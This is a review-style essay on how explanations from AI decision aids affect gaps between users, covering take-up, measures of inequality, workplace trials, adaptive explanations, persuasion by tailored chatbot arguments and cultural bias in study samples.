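*What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues) brought together 12 reviews of public health measures in high-income countries. Media campaigns against smoking widened the gap between people with more income or education and people with less, according to a review of 18 studies. A national campaign to increase folic acid intake also widened the gap and free supplements narrowed it, but each of these two results comes from a single study.

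Lorenc and colleagues tentatively conclude that measures aimed at individual behaviour, such as information campaigns, are more likely to widen gaps than measures that change prices, resources or working conditions. An AI explanation resembles such a campaign because it provides information and relies on people to use it.

A measure can benefit one group more than others without increasing inequality if that group was worse off to begin with. Several ethnic minorities in the UK smoke less than white people do, for example, so a measure that reduced smoking most among white people could narrow the gap. An audit of an AI explanation therefore has to measure how well each group decides without the explanation, which requires a comparison group that sees only the AI's advice.

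### Where a gap can open

Veinot, Mitchell and Ancker (2018), in *Good intentions are not enough*, give examples of digital health tools that widened gaps because advantaged people had better access to them, used them more, stuck with them for longer or benefited more from them.

Access to explanations depends on which product a person uses. A clinic might buy a system that outlines the suspicious features of a mole, while a patient's free phone app shows only the label. The patient then can't see the reasons for the label, however curious they are.

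The people whose choices a decision aid would change most may be the least likely to use it. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, invited 29,451 older patients in California to try software for choosing a prescription drug insurance plan. Only 1,185 enrolled. Of these, 96% had used their clinic's online records in the previous three years, compared with 69% of everyone invited. The researchers used a statistical model to predict whose choices the software would change most, and found that these people were the least likely to enrol. Most of them never tried the software, so its effect on them is a prediction, and the model did not assess whether changing plans would be a good decision.

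One version of the software showed each plan's estimated cost and quality rating. A second version added a score that combined the two and marked three plans as recommended. The rate of switching plans was 10 percentage points higher with the recommendations than in a group that got neither version. No version gave recommendations without also showing the costs and ratings behind them, so the trial can't show what reasons add to advice.

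*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) tested an optional "why?" button in an AI program that teaches students an algorithm and gives them hints. Of the 30 students who had the button and received hints, 24 pressed it at least once. The other six said that the hints were clear enough already or that they hadn't wanted hints. An eye tracker showed that those who pressed it looked at explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, with a range from less than a second to 140 seconds. Students higher in need for cognition looked at the explanations for longer.

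Looking at explanations more did not clearly lead to more learning. The 24 students who opened explanations achieved 49% of the improvement still possible after a first test, compared with 45% for the 17 students who got hints without the explanation button, a difference that could be due to chance. Need for cognition did not clearly change the effect of explanations on learning, but conscientiousness (being organised and diligent) seemed to. Less conscientious students learned more with explanations, while more conscientious students learned less.

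This result is fragile (p = 0.035). The researchers tested 11 traits, and if none of them mattered, there would still be about a 43% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. They also left out the six students who never pressed the button, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. Even so, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) tailored the hints' explanations to both traits.

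Cau and Spano observe that differences by need for cognition have appeared almost only when people had to ask for explanations or gave their own answer first. That would make sense if the trait mainly affects whether people take up the help. However, in a separate experiment by the same researchers, in which people assessed job applicants and got AI help only on request, need for cognition made no difference to accuracy.

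Continued use can also vary between users. Veinot, in *Health Informatics and Health Equity*, lists online programmes for quitting smoking, losing weight and treating mental illness that less educated people were less likely to stick with. Someone who opens ten AI explanations without changing a decision has good reason to ignore the next one, even though it may reveal a mistake. A half-hour experiment won't detect this decline in use.

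Finally, people who read the same explanation can benefit from it differently. When explanations were available in the hint study, students with high reading proficiency found the hints less confusing, while weaker readers found them more confusing.

The stages multiply, as these invented figures show.

| | Stronger users | Weaker users |
|---|---|---|
| Have a system with explanations | 90% | 80% |
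| Of those, start opening them | 60% | 30% |
| Of those, still open them after a month | 80% | 60% |
| Gain in accuracy for people who keep reading | 5 points | 5 points |
| Average gain across the whole group | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |

The explanation works equally well for everyone who keeps reading it, but stronger users as a group gain three times as much because more of them keep reading. An experiment that showed every participant the explanation would find no gap.

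### How to measure a gap

If a display raises a strong group from 80% to 90% correct and a weak group from 40% to 55%, whether the gap has narrowed depends on how it is measured.

| Measure | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in correct answers | 40 points | 35 points | Narrows |
| Strong group's correct answers relative to the weak group's | 2 times | 1.6 times | Narrows |
| Weak group's errors relative to the strong group's | 3 times | 4.5 times | Widens |
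| Strong group's odds of being right relative to the weak group's | 6 times | 7.4 times | Widens |

The difference in points is useful for finding where a display helps most. The display gives the weak group 15 more right answers per 100 and the strong group 10 more, so if the cases are equally serious, a hospital that can afford it for only one group should choose the weak one.

Error rates are useful for asking who remains at risk. The strong group's error rate halves, from 20% to 10%, but the weak group's falls by only a quarter, from 60% to 45%. If the groups are the same size, the weak group's share of all errors rises from 75% to 82%. A regulator worried about patients who see weaker doctors would want to know this share, along with the error rates themselves, because the share can look alarming even when both groups make very few mistakes.

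Many analyses in this field use odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Here the display multiplies the strong group's odds by 2.25 and the weak group's by 1.83, so a standard model would show an interaction in favour of the strong group even though the weak group gained more right answers. A study that reports only an odds ratio, without the four underlying percentages, leaves readers unable to tell whether the gap between the groups in percentage points grew or shrank.

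Any overall measure can also hide a gap on the cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is usually right, a weak group that defers to it more will catch up overall while falling further behind on those cases.

### Trials of AI assistance at work

Larger trials have measured gaps between workers with and without AI assistance. They varied access to an assistant but not explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations.

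*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies, and gave agents access at different times. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. For four weeks, 5,940 agents answered customers' messages, and about half of them received suggested diagnoses and solutions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) reports a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom got business advice from an assistant built on GPT-4.

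Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an online experiment rather than a workplace trial. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without an AI assistant.

| Study | Effect on the weaker group | Effect on the stronger group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
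| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 30% more problems solved per hour | Small gain in speed, small loss of quality | Narrowed |
| Ni and colleagues, lowest and highest fifths | Customer ratings up 0.81 on a five-point scale | Ratings down 0.28 | Narrowed |
| Otis and colleagues | Business results nearly 10% worse | Results perhaps 15% better | Widened |
| Cruces and colleagues, by education | Score up 1.24 standard deviations | Score up 0.83 | Narrowed by three-quarters |

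At Alibaba, the gap narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. Their customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Bad suggestions are unlikely to be the cause, since the best agents used suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the weakest. (Unlike in the insurance trial, the people with most to gain used the help most.) Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine, which better explanations would not fix. When these agents used it, they spent longer away in other customers' chats and replied more slowly.

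The estimated effects on Alibaba's lowest- and highest-rated agents may be too large. Ni and colleagues grouped agents by their ratings before the trial, so the lowest fifth included some who had just had an unlucky month and would have improved anyway. The paper's main equations adjust only for time trends that all agents share. If the analysis by fifths did the same, regression to the mean would exaggerate both the gains at the bottom and the losses at the top. The effects on the five groups also average about 0.16 points, counting one unclear effect as zero, while the effect on all agents together was 0.04. Differences in how many ratings each group received might explain this gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found effects in the same direction, but with much smaller losses at the top.

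The Kenyan trial comes closest to addressing appropriate reliance. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, strong and weak entrepreneurs differed in which advice they chose to act on, but did not appear to differ in the questions they asked or the advice they received. An explanation might help with that choice, but only if weaker entrepreneurs could judge the reasons, and the trial did not test this. The trial found no clear average effect on revenue or profit, so reporting only the average would have hidden the losses.

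Gaps between users may narrow when the assistant's advice is usually worth following. Support agents solve fairly standard problems, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that weaker agents began to write more like the best ones. Business owners face open-ended problems, where a suggestion that suits one shop may ruin another. This fits the gain formula, since deferring to the AI helps only when it is more accurate than the person. The type of work cannot be the whole explanation, because results differ even among software developers. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments in which less experienced developers gained most from AI, but also data on 160,000 developers in which experienced developers gained most.

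The gap between users may also stay narrow only while they have the assistant. In the Argentine experiment, AI reduced the gap between more and less educated people from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. On follow-up questions without AI, less educated people who had used it earlier did slightly better than those who had not, but a sizeable education gap returned.

### Remedies

Designers could require more checking from people who check least. Buçinca and colleagues proposed stricter cognitive forcing for people low in need for cognition, but designers could also base the requirement on behaviour, such as accepting every answer within two seconds. Extra checking would help people who can find the AI's mistakes but don't look for them. If people lack the knowledge to find mistakes, forcing may only make them accept less advice, which makes them less accurate when the AI is better at the task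 than they are. A trial would need to measure how well people can check the AI's answers as well as how willing they are to do so.

Fewer, better-placed prompts would demand less effort from everyone. The calibrated system, for example, labelled 20 moles at 90% confidence and 30 at 60%. Asking users to look again only at the 30 uncertain moles would cover 12 of its 14 mistakes with three-fifths of the prompts needed for all 50 moles. It would miss the two mistakes made at 90% confidence, which could be the most dangerous. The evidence from medicine is mildly encouraging. Veinot lists three studies of reminders to screen patients. One may have favoured disadvantaged groups, and the other two found no effect on gaps. Feedback comparing 198 medical practices was associated with larger blood pressure improvements among white and better-off patients, but that study had no control group.

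The most direct way to improve take-up is to require no effort from users. According to *What works to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in hospitalisations and readmissions?*, people in difficult circumstances tend to benefit less from measures that require a lot of initiative. *Automatic Enrollment in Patient Portal Systems Mitigates the Digital Divide in Healthcare* reports that when a health system enrolled patients in its online portal automatically, gaps in activation by race, ethnicity and language shrank but did not disappear.

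The equivalent for explanations is to show them without requiring a click. But this guarantees only that they appear on the screen, and the gap between users can shift from who opens explanations to who benefits from them. A written rationale shown to everyone may help a specialist spot an error but make a patient more likely to defer to the AI. Showing reasons by default makes most sense when anyone can check them at a glance, as with a route drawn through a maze.

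*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that light guidance and training reduced the differences between people using generative AI without lowering their average performance. Smaller differences are an improvement only if the weakest performers did better, so such trials should report how each group's scores changed.

Judging any of these remedies requires results by group, which medical researchers often omit. *Which public health interventions are effective in reducing morbidity, mortality* examined 60 reviews of measures against childhood infections, and only 20 gave results for different groups. Lorenc and colleagues recommend publishing every planned comparison between groups, whether or not it is statistically significant, because otherwise readers will see mainly the striking ones. A useful report on AI advice would give each group's size, its accuracy without the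 AI, its use of the explanations, and its results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Is a wider gap always a reason to reject a tool?

A tool that takes effort may be worth having even if it widens the gap between users. Suppose cognitive forcing raises strong doctors' accuracy from 80% to 88% and weak doctors' from 60% to 63%. The gap grows from 20 points to 25, but both groups give their patients better care. Withholding the tool would keep the gap smaller, but both groups and their patients would be worse off.

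This is a good argument against banning the tool, but it assumes that nobody loses, and the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs did lose. It also compares forcing only with doing nothing. Suppose the hospital could instead show a simple warning on uncertain cases, which would raise strong doctors' accuracy to 83% and weak doctors' to 66%. With equal numbers of each, forcing adds 5.5 points on average and the warning 4.5. Forcing is therefore the better choice if only the total number of errors matters, but a hospital that gives priority to patients who see weak doctors should choose the warning, because it leaves those patients with 34 errors per 100 cases instead of 37. If the hospital could reliably tell strong doctors from weak ones, it could give each group the design that suits it and do better than with either design alone.

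## Trials of explanations adapted to the user

Giving each person the design that suits them works at least as well as giving everyone the same design if the system sorts people correctly, but sorting is never perfect, and the gain may be small even when it is correct. In several trials, people made better decisions with adaptive help than with fixed help. The improvement seems to come mainly from adapting to the AI's mistakes or to a person's recent behaviour. None of these trials shows that matching explanations to a stable personality trait beats giving everyone the better design.

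### What tailoring is worth

Suppose equal numbers of experts and novices use an AI system with one of two displays, A and B.

| Correct decisions | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | 66% |
| Novices | 60% | 68% |
| Average | 65% | 67% |

If everyone has to use the same design, B is the better choice, with an average of 67%. Giving A to the experts and B to the novices raises the average to 69%, so tailoring is worth 2 points. In general,

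value of tailoring = average of each group's best result − best average for any single design,

where larger groups count for more in both averages.

This value is positive only if different groups do best with different designs, so an interaction alone is not enough. If experts scored only 64% with A, switching from A to B would help novices by 8 points and experts by 2. That is an interaction, but both groups would do best with B, so tailoring would have no value.

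Sorting mistakes quickly erase the gain. If the system misplaces a quarter of each group, experts average 69% and novices 66%, for an overall average of 67.5%, only half a point better than giving everyone B. If it misplaces more than a third, it does worse than giving everyone B. Giving A to a novice lowers the score by 8 points, compared with 4 for giving B to an expert, so the system should show A only to people who are more than two-thirds likely to be experts.

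A system can classify situations as well as users, and the same formula applies. For example, it might treat questions differently when the AI is likely to be wrong or when the user has just lost trust in it.

### Doubts about personalisation

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) question whether designers should pursue fine-grained personalisation. They asked 149 people to act as moderators for a social media site. An AI had labelled 100 comments as toxic or non-toxic, and participants had 20 minutes to check as many as they could. The system highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each label, and participants could correct the label.

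The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. They compared these with how much people engaged with the system, how much they trusted it, how well they felt they understood it and how well they answered 12 questions about how it worked. Only age and openness (curiosity and receptiveness to new ideas) were related to actual understanding. Scores were about half a point lower, out of 15, for each extra ten years of age and for each extra point on the seven-point openness scale.

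The evidence is stronger for the age result (p = 0.005) than for the openness result (p = 0.026). With eight characteristics and four outcomes, one or two results below 0.05 would be unsurprising even if none of the characteristics had an effect. The questionnaire also measured openness with only two questions.

Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be more alike than different. But everyone in their study saw the same kind of explanation, so the results fill only one column of a table like the one above. Two groups could understand highlighted words equally well and still differ by ten points when given a written reason instead. Older people might also do worse with every design, in which case their age wouldn't help in choosing which one to show them.

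The study also did not measure need for cognition, numeracy or skill at moderating. Nearly all participants rated their AI experience between 1 and 4 out of 10, so it provides little evidence about specialists. Its results are a good reason not to assume that a trait matters, but it did not test whether tailoring explanations works.

Research on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or products, has not settled who benefits from explanations either. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 124 papers containing 158 user studies of explained recommendations. Researchers recorded participants' ages in 114 of the studies, but few studies in this field have examined how different users respond to explanations. Researchers also evaluated the explanations too differently for a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically.

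Letting users choose their own explanations would avoid the need to classify users, but they may not choose well. Wardatzky and colleagues describe a music study in which people with different personalities responded to different reasons for trying a new artist. Participants were not very good at judging which kind of reason would persuade them most.

### Explanations fitted to personality

In the tutoring program with a "why?" button, students low in need for cognition looked at the explanations less, and less conscientious students seemed to learn more from them. Students low in both traits might therefore benefit from explanations they were unlikely to open. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* reports a trial with 39 such students.

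Sixteen students used the original program, in which they had to press the button to open the explanation. The other 23 used a version that opened the first page of the explanation along with each hint. If they tried to close the page within 27 seconds, the program displayed a message with reasons to read it and asked whether they were sure. Three of these 23 students never received a hint, which left 20.

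Fourteen of the 20 students with the new version read beyond the first page, compared with three of the 16 who had the button. The new-version group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, against 7 seconds for the button group. It also achieved about 70% of the improvement still possible after a first test, while the button group achieved about 20%.

Opening the page automatically probably accounted for most of the effect, since seven of the ten students who saw the message closed the explanation anyway. Students also spent less time on the first page as the novelty wore off. They typically looked at it for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time onwards.

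The difference in learning, 2.9 standard deviations, is implausibly large for such a small change. In the earlier study, students who had hints but no explanation button achieved 45% of the possible improvement, so the 16 students with the button may have done unusually badly. The new version may well help, but a larger trial is needed to check by how much.

The adaptive version worked better than the original fixed one, but every student in the trial was low in both traits, so the new version may be better for everyone. To show that tailoring helps, the researchers would also have to give both versions to conscientious students, who seemed to learn less with explanations in the earlier study. *Toward Personalized XAI* suggested discouraging those students from opening explanations, or finding ways to make explanations useful to them, but the later trial tested neither idea.

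A user's role may be a more practical basis for tailoring explanations than personality, because a system can usually identify it without a questionnaire. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* describes a study by Kim and colleagues of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones. These preferences do not show how the explanations affected decisions.

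### Letting an algorithm choose the help

Designers may be able to learn from data which help suits which user. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried this with a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

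Reinforcement learning is a method for finding the actions that earn the most reward. The "offline" kind learns from existing records, so it does not experiment on users while it learns. Buçinca and colleagues began with records from 142 people, each of whom answered 24 questions with help chosen largely at random.

They then described the situation behind each answer using five facts:

- whether the person was high or low in need for cognition
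- which of four considerations decided the question, such as safety or the fictional person's goal
- whether the AI was right
- whether the person had answered at least about 60% of earlier questions on that consideration correctly
- whether the person had done well on three opening questions without help

Four considerations and two possibilities for each of the other facts make 64 situations. With four kinds of help in each, the algorithm has to fill in a table of 256 scores. It goes through the recorded answers one at a time and adjusts the matching score:

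new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the next situation − old score).

Here α sets the size of each adjustment and γ sets how much future rewards count. To maximise accuracy, the researchers set γ to zero and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a score is 0.50 and α is 0.1, a right answer raises it to 0.55 and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.45. After many passes through the records, each score settles near the share of answers people got right in that situation with that help. The finished policy gives the help with the highest score for the current situation.

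To maximise learning instead, the researchers based the reward on whether the person later answered a question about the same consideration correctly without help. They also raised γ to 0.99, so that later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones.

The 142 people gave 3,408 answers, or about 13 for each of the 256 scores. Some entries in the table must therefore reflect chance.

Even so, in two experiments with 316 and 964 new people, participants made more right decisions with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, the policy also led to more right decisions than explanations alone or help chosen at random. People low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time with the policy in that experiment, while the AI was right 73% of the time.

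However, the policy was given information about whether the AI was right, which no real system can have. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The policy mostly showed advice when the AI was right and withheld or hid it when the AI was wrong. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, so it would withhold some right advice and show some wrong advice.

People could have done much better if they had always known when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition answered 59% of questions correctly alone and 75% with the accuracy policy, and the AI was right on 71%. If they had followed the AI's advice whenever it was right and answered the remaining questions as well as they did alone, they would have scored about 88%.

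The experiments also don't show that a system has to take a person's need for cognition into account. The accuracy policies for high and low scorers did not differ significantly, and neither experiment included a learned policy that ignored the trait. The learning policies did differ, but neither group learned more with them than with a recommendation and an explanation every time. In the first experiment, low scorers learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but the larger experiment did not replicate this.

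High scorers did press the help button more often than low scorers (52% of the time versus 21% in the original records). Low scorers therefore usually went without help when they had to request it.

The best design may also depend on whether the designer wants users to learn or to avoid errors when the AI is wrong. In the larger experiment, low scorers who always saw an explanation without a recommendation learned more than those who saw both, but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.04), so this trade-off may not be real.

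*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes training an AI model so that the advice itself suits one expert. The method estimates how often the expert is right and how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts them. It also accounts for the time a disagreement takes, and gives advice only when the expected benefit is large enough.

Suppose an expert and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question and the AI is 70% likely to be right. An expert who accepts the AI's advice half the time gains 20 percentage points of accuracy on average (half the difference between 70% and 30%). One who accepts it a tenth of the time gains only 4 points, which may not justify the interruption. In simulations based on real data, AI advisers trained to account for this added more value than ordinary ones. But the simulations had to assume how experts respond to advice, and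 real experts may change their habits once the advice changes.

### Adapting to mistakes a person has just made

A person's behaviour can show how they use advice more directly than a personality questionnaire can. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), participants played a doctor treating aliens. They solved a logic puzzle to choose each alien's medicine and had 20 minutes to treat as many as possible.

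Some puzzles were *probe questions*, on which the researchers had the AI recommend a wrong medicine. They used these questions to predict whether a participant would be in the more overreliant half on later puzzles. Two well-chosen probes predicted this with more than 90% accuracy. In the example with designs A and B, tailoring with a 10% error rate would still gain 1.4 of the 2 points it could gain without errors.

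In a second study, the researchers used two probes to decide whether a person should next get no advice, advice before their first answer, or advice after it. Their policies avoided showing overreliers a recommendation when the AI was uncertain. Less overreliant people could still see one, because they could often recognise that it was wrong and use that to find the right medicine faster.

Overreliers were more accurate with the personalised policy than with the fixed ones, while the other participants did about equally well with every policy. Designers may not need to sort people to get this benefit. If less overreliant people would be just as accurate with the help meant for overreliers, everyone could have it and nobody would need to answer probes. Sorting might then save time for the less overreliant people without making anyone more accurate.

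An exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues also suggests that people's strategies depend on the help they have already seen. People who have seen only advice given before they answer may use it differently from people who have seen a mixture. A label based on two early probes could therefore become outdated, and a system might have to test people again.

Probes require questions with known answers, and they expose people to advice that the designers know is wrong. This is harmless in a task about imaginary aliens, but a hospital would have to use past cases or correct the doctor before the decision affected a patient.

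### Adapting to trust from one question to the next

Trust in an AI can rise or fall within a single session. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in a simulated AI out of 10 after each of 30 questions. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each question, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and then learned which answer was right.

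Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore designed a system that gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was 4 or below, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. It gave no reasons when trust was between these levels.

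One experiment tested this system with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 60 people answering science questions. Half of the participants got the adaptive version.

| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

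Experiments with the simulated AI also included people who saw explanations on every question. Adaptive explanations generally worked better than constant ones, and always showing doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate than showing none. These results are the most direct evidence that adaptive explanations can work better than either always or never showing explanations.

But only 20 or 30 people used each version, and the reported significance tests compared adaptive explanations with none, not with constant ones. Also, no group saw explanations just as rarely but at random moments. People may read an explanation more carefully because it is rare, whatever their level of trust.

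The explanations can change trust, so the people at low-trust moments may differ between the groups. Khanna and colleagues' attitude ratings had the same weakness.

Outside an experiment, a system would also need a way to estimate how much a person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and other features of the session. Their best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method was good at detecting when trust was low or high. Asking people to rate their trust after every question would work but would quickly annoy a busy doctor. The participants also learned the right answer each time, which gave them a basis for adjusting their trust that a doctor often lacks.

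High trust helps people who are much less accurate than the AI, so the system would do better to compare a person's trust with both their own accuracy and the AI's.

### Advice fitted to a person's life

Tailoring can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank the shares of three drug companies, discuss them with a chatbot, and then rank them again. The researchers chose companies for which several rankings were defensible. They assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for, using each equally often.

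For half of the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age or income. Separately, it matched its writing style to the personality of half of the participants. The companies' figures and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

Among people who heard arguments fitted to their circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who heard general arguments. The first group also moved closer to the chatbot's ranking. Matching the style of the arguments to personality had a smaller effect (53.3% against 40.8%), which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

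The chatbot's ranking was unrelated to which shares were better, so the extra movement towards it was deference. The study cannot show whether tailored arguments led to better decisions than general ones, because there was no correct ranking. People who heard the tailored arguments felt more influenced, but they did not rate the chatbot as noticeably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Exploratory results suggest that less experienced investors were easier to influence.

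Fitted arguments had almost no advantage, however, in participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company. The difference between their ratings of the chatbot's top and bottom choices moved in the chatbot's favour by 27.6 points with fitted arguments and 27.4 points with general ones. The fitted arguments may therefore have changed choices between companies that participants rated about equally, without making them much keener to invest than the general arguments did.

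### Privacy, stereotyping and steering

Personalisation can require a lot of sensitive information. The chatbot's profile of each person included age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and values. Commercial systems are also moving towards using such information. According to Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT gained a feature in June 2026 that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for more personal answers.

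Even two probe questions create a record that could harm someone. An employer might use a record of which staff accepted wrong advice to decide on promotions or dismissals. A system could reduce this risk by adapting during a session and then deleting what it inferred. The expected gain may also be too small to justify collecting a personality profile. It is only half a point of accuracy in the example where the system misplaces a quarter of users.

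Tailoring by group also treats many people according to an average that does not describe them. In the study of comment moderation, age and understanding had a correlation of −0.24. If the distributions of both are roughly bell-shaped, the older of two randomly chosen people would still understand the system better about 42% of the time. A company that gave everyone over 50 a simplified explanation would therefore underestimate many of them.

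Another objection to withholding explanations is that people may want a reason for a decision even if it does not make them more accurate. Designers could vary what appears first and let users click to see the rest. Users could then choose what to see, but those low in need for cognition seldom click, so many of them will see only what appears by default.

A system can use the same information about a person to correct their judgement or to exploit them. Wardatzky and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations matched to users' personalities persuaded them to try films that had not interested them before. Users may welcome this when choosing a film, but a bank could use the same method to sell them an expensive loan.

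Srinivasan and Thomason oppose manipulation and recommend telling users when a system estimates their trust. Yet in one experiment, they showed people with low trust the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds, although the system was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not improve decisions. For people with high trust, a ten-second pause before their final answer reduced overreliance without deceiving them.

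Disclosing that a system tailors its arguments may not protect people by itself. Participants in the stock study noticed that the chatbot had tailored its arguments to them, but they still moved towards its ranking. Designers should also test a tailored system with both right and wrong advice before releasing it, to see whether the tailoring only increases deference.

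## Reviews of who was studied: culture and narrow samples

Most studies of AI explanations have recruited people in Western countries, which psychologists call *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Designers can fit explanations only to the kinds of people researchers have studied, and *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024), the main review of the problem, reports that WEIRD societies contain about 12% of the world's population. The review gives good evidence that researchers know little about everyone else, but there is much less evidence on whether explanations work differently for them.

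### Who took part in 206 studies

In July 2022, Peters and Carman searched three databases for studies that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. They got 2,523 results, removed 535 duplicates and screened the titles and abstracts of the other 1,988. They discarded 1,796, mostly technical papers, and added 14 by following citations. The final 206 papers were all in English and had more than five participants each. Nearly all were from 2019 or later.

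The two researchers coded every paper separately and then settled their disagreements. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What the coding recorded | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences | 193 of 206 | 93.7% |
| No country or region given for participants | 99 of 206 | 48.1% |
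| Only WEIRD participants | 87 of 107 | 81.3% |
| Both WEIRD and other participants | 11 of 107 | 10.3% |
| Only non-WEIRD participants | 9 of 107 | 8.4% |
| Conclusions about people beyond those studied | 75 of 107 | 70.1% |

The last four rows cover only the 107 papers that gave a country or region. Of these, 53 mentioned the United States, five China and four India. The 81% figure could be too high or too low for the field as a whole, because the other 99 papers gave no location. The share across all 206 papers could be anywhere from 42%, if none of those 99 relied only on WEIRD participants, to 90%, if all of them did.

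Among the papers with only WEIRD participants, 63 of 87 drew conclusions about users or people in general. So did five of the nine with only non-WEIRD participants, so the problem is not limited to studies of Westerners. Peters and Carman coded strictly, and one broad sentence was enough for a paper to count. Even verb tense could matter. In one paper they counted "users understand" as too broad, but would have accepted "users understood". The 70% figure therefore partly reflects how researchers word their findings.

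Peters and Carman then examined 34 literature reviews in the same way. Of these, 28 did not mention that culture might affect how people respond to explanations, 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling, and 28 generalised beyond the people studied, including the only review that warned against overgeneralising.

These counts show a gap in knowledge, but not that results would differ elsewhere, because a finding from Ohio may hold equally well in Kerala. The full title of AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the study shows a "pro-western cultural bias in the way AI decisions are explained". That claim depends on a separate argument that Peters and Carman draw from psychology.

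### Explaining people and explaining machines

Peters and Carman contrast individualist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as independent of others, with collectivist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as connected to others. In the studies they cite, people from individualist countries such as the United States mostly explained behaviour by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character. People from India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited circumstances, social norms or roles. For example, the first group might explain a bank robbery by what the robber wanted, while the second might explain it by his economic hardship.

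Peters and Carman argue that most AI explanations are of the first kind, which they call internalist. In their review, 183 of the 206 papers focused on explanations of a model's internal workings, such as how much weight it gave each feature. Only seven considered explanations that cited social rules, context or social functions. Some explanations described the software as if it had a mind. The learning program Wiski, for example, told students that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman's alternative is to say that the exercise suited most other users at the same level. They suggest that people in collectivist cultures may find internalist explanations less satisfying and trustworthy.

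| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People in different countries explain human behaviour differently | Shown in several psychological studies |
| Most tested AI explanations describe the model's internal workings | Shown by the count of papers |
| People want the same kind of explanation for a machine as for a person | Inferred |
| People in collectivist cultures respond less well to internalist AI explanations | Inferred, and tested in none of the 206 papers |
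| Their decisions with AI suffer as a result | Not tested |

Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody has tested their main prediction. They also warn against treating everyone in a country as alike.

The third step is the weakest. A heatmap of a mole counts as internalist because it describes what influenced the model, but the user sees an uneven edge, which is a fact about the mole. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) shows how blurred the distinction can be. In the study, the explanation for why a household robot cooked a meal was "It was close to a usual mealtime." The paper classed this as an explanation by the robot's belief, but the sentence mentions only a circumstance.

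Their 468 participants, all from a UK sample, rated how useful such explanations were. They preferred explanations that gave both the robot's belief and its goal. Some ratings were also related to whether participants attributed events to individuals or to the interaction between individuals and their situation. Psychologists have linked this difference in thinking style to culture, and measuring it in each person avoids guessing it from nationality. The study did not measure participants' decisions.

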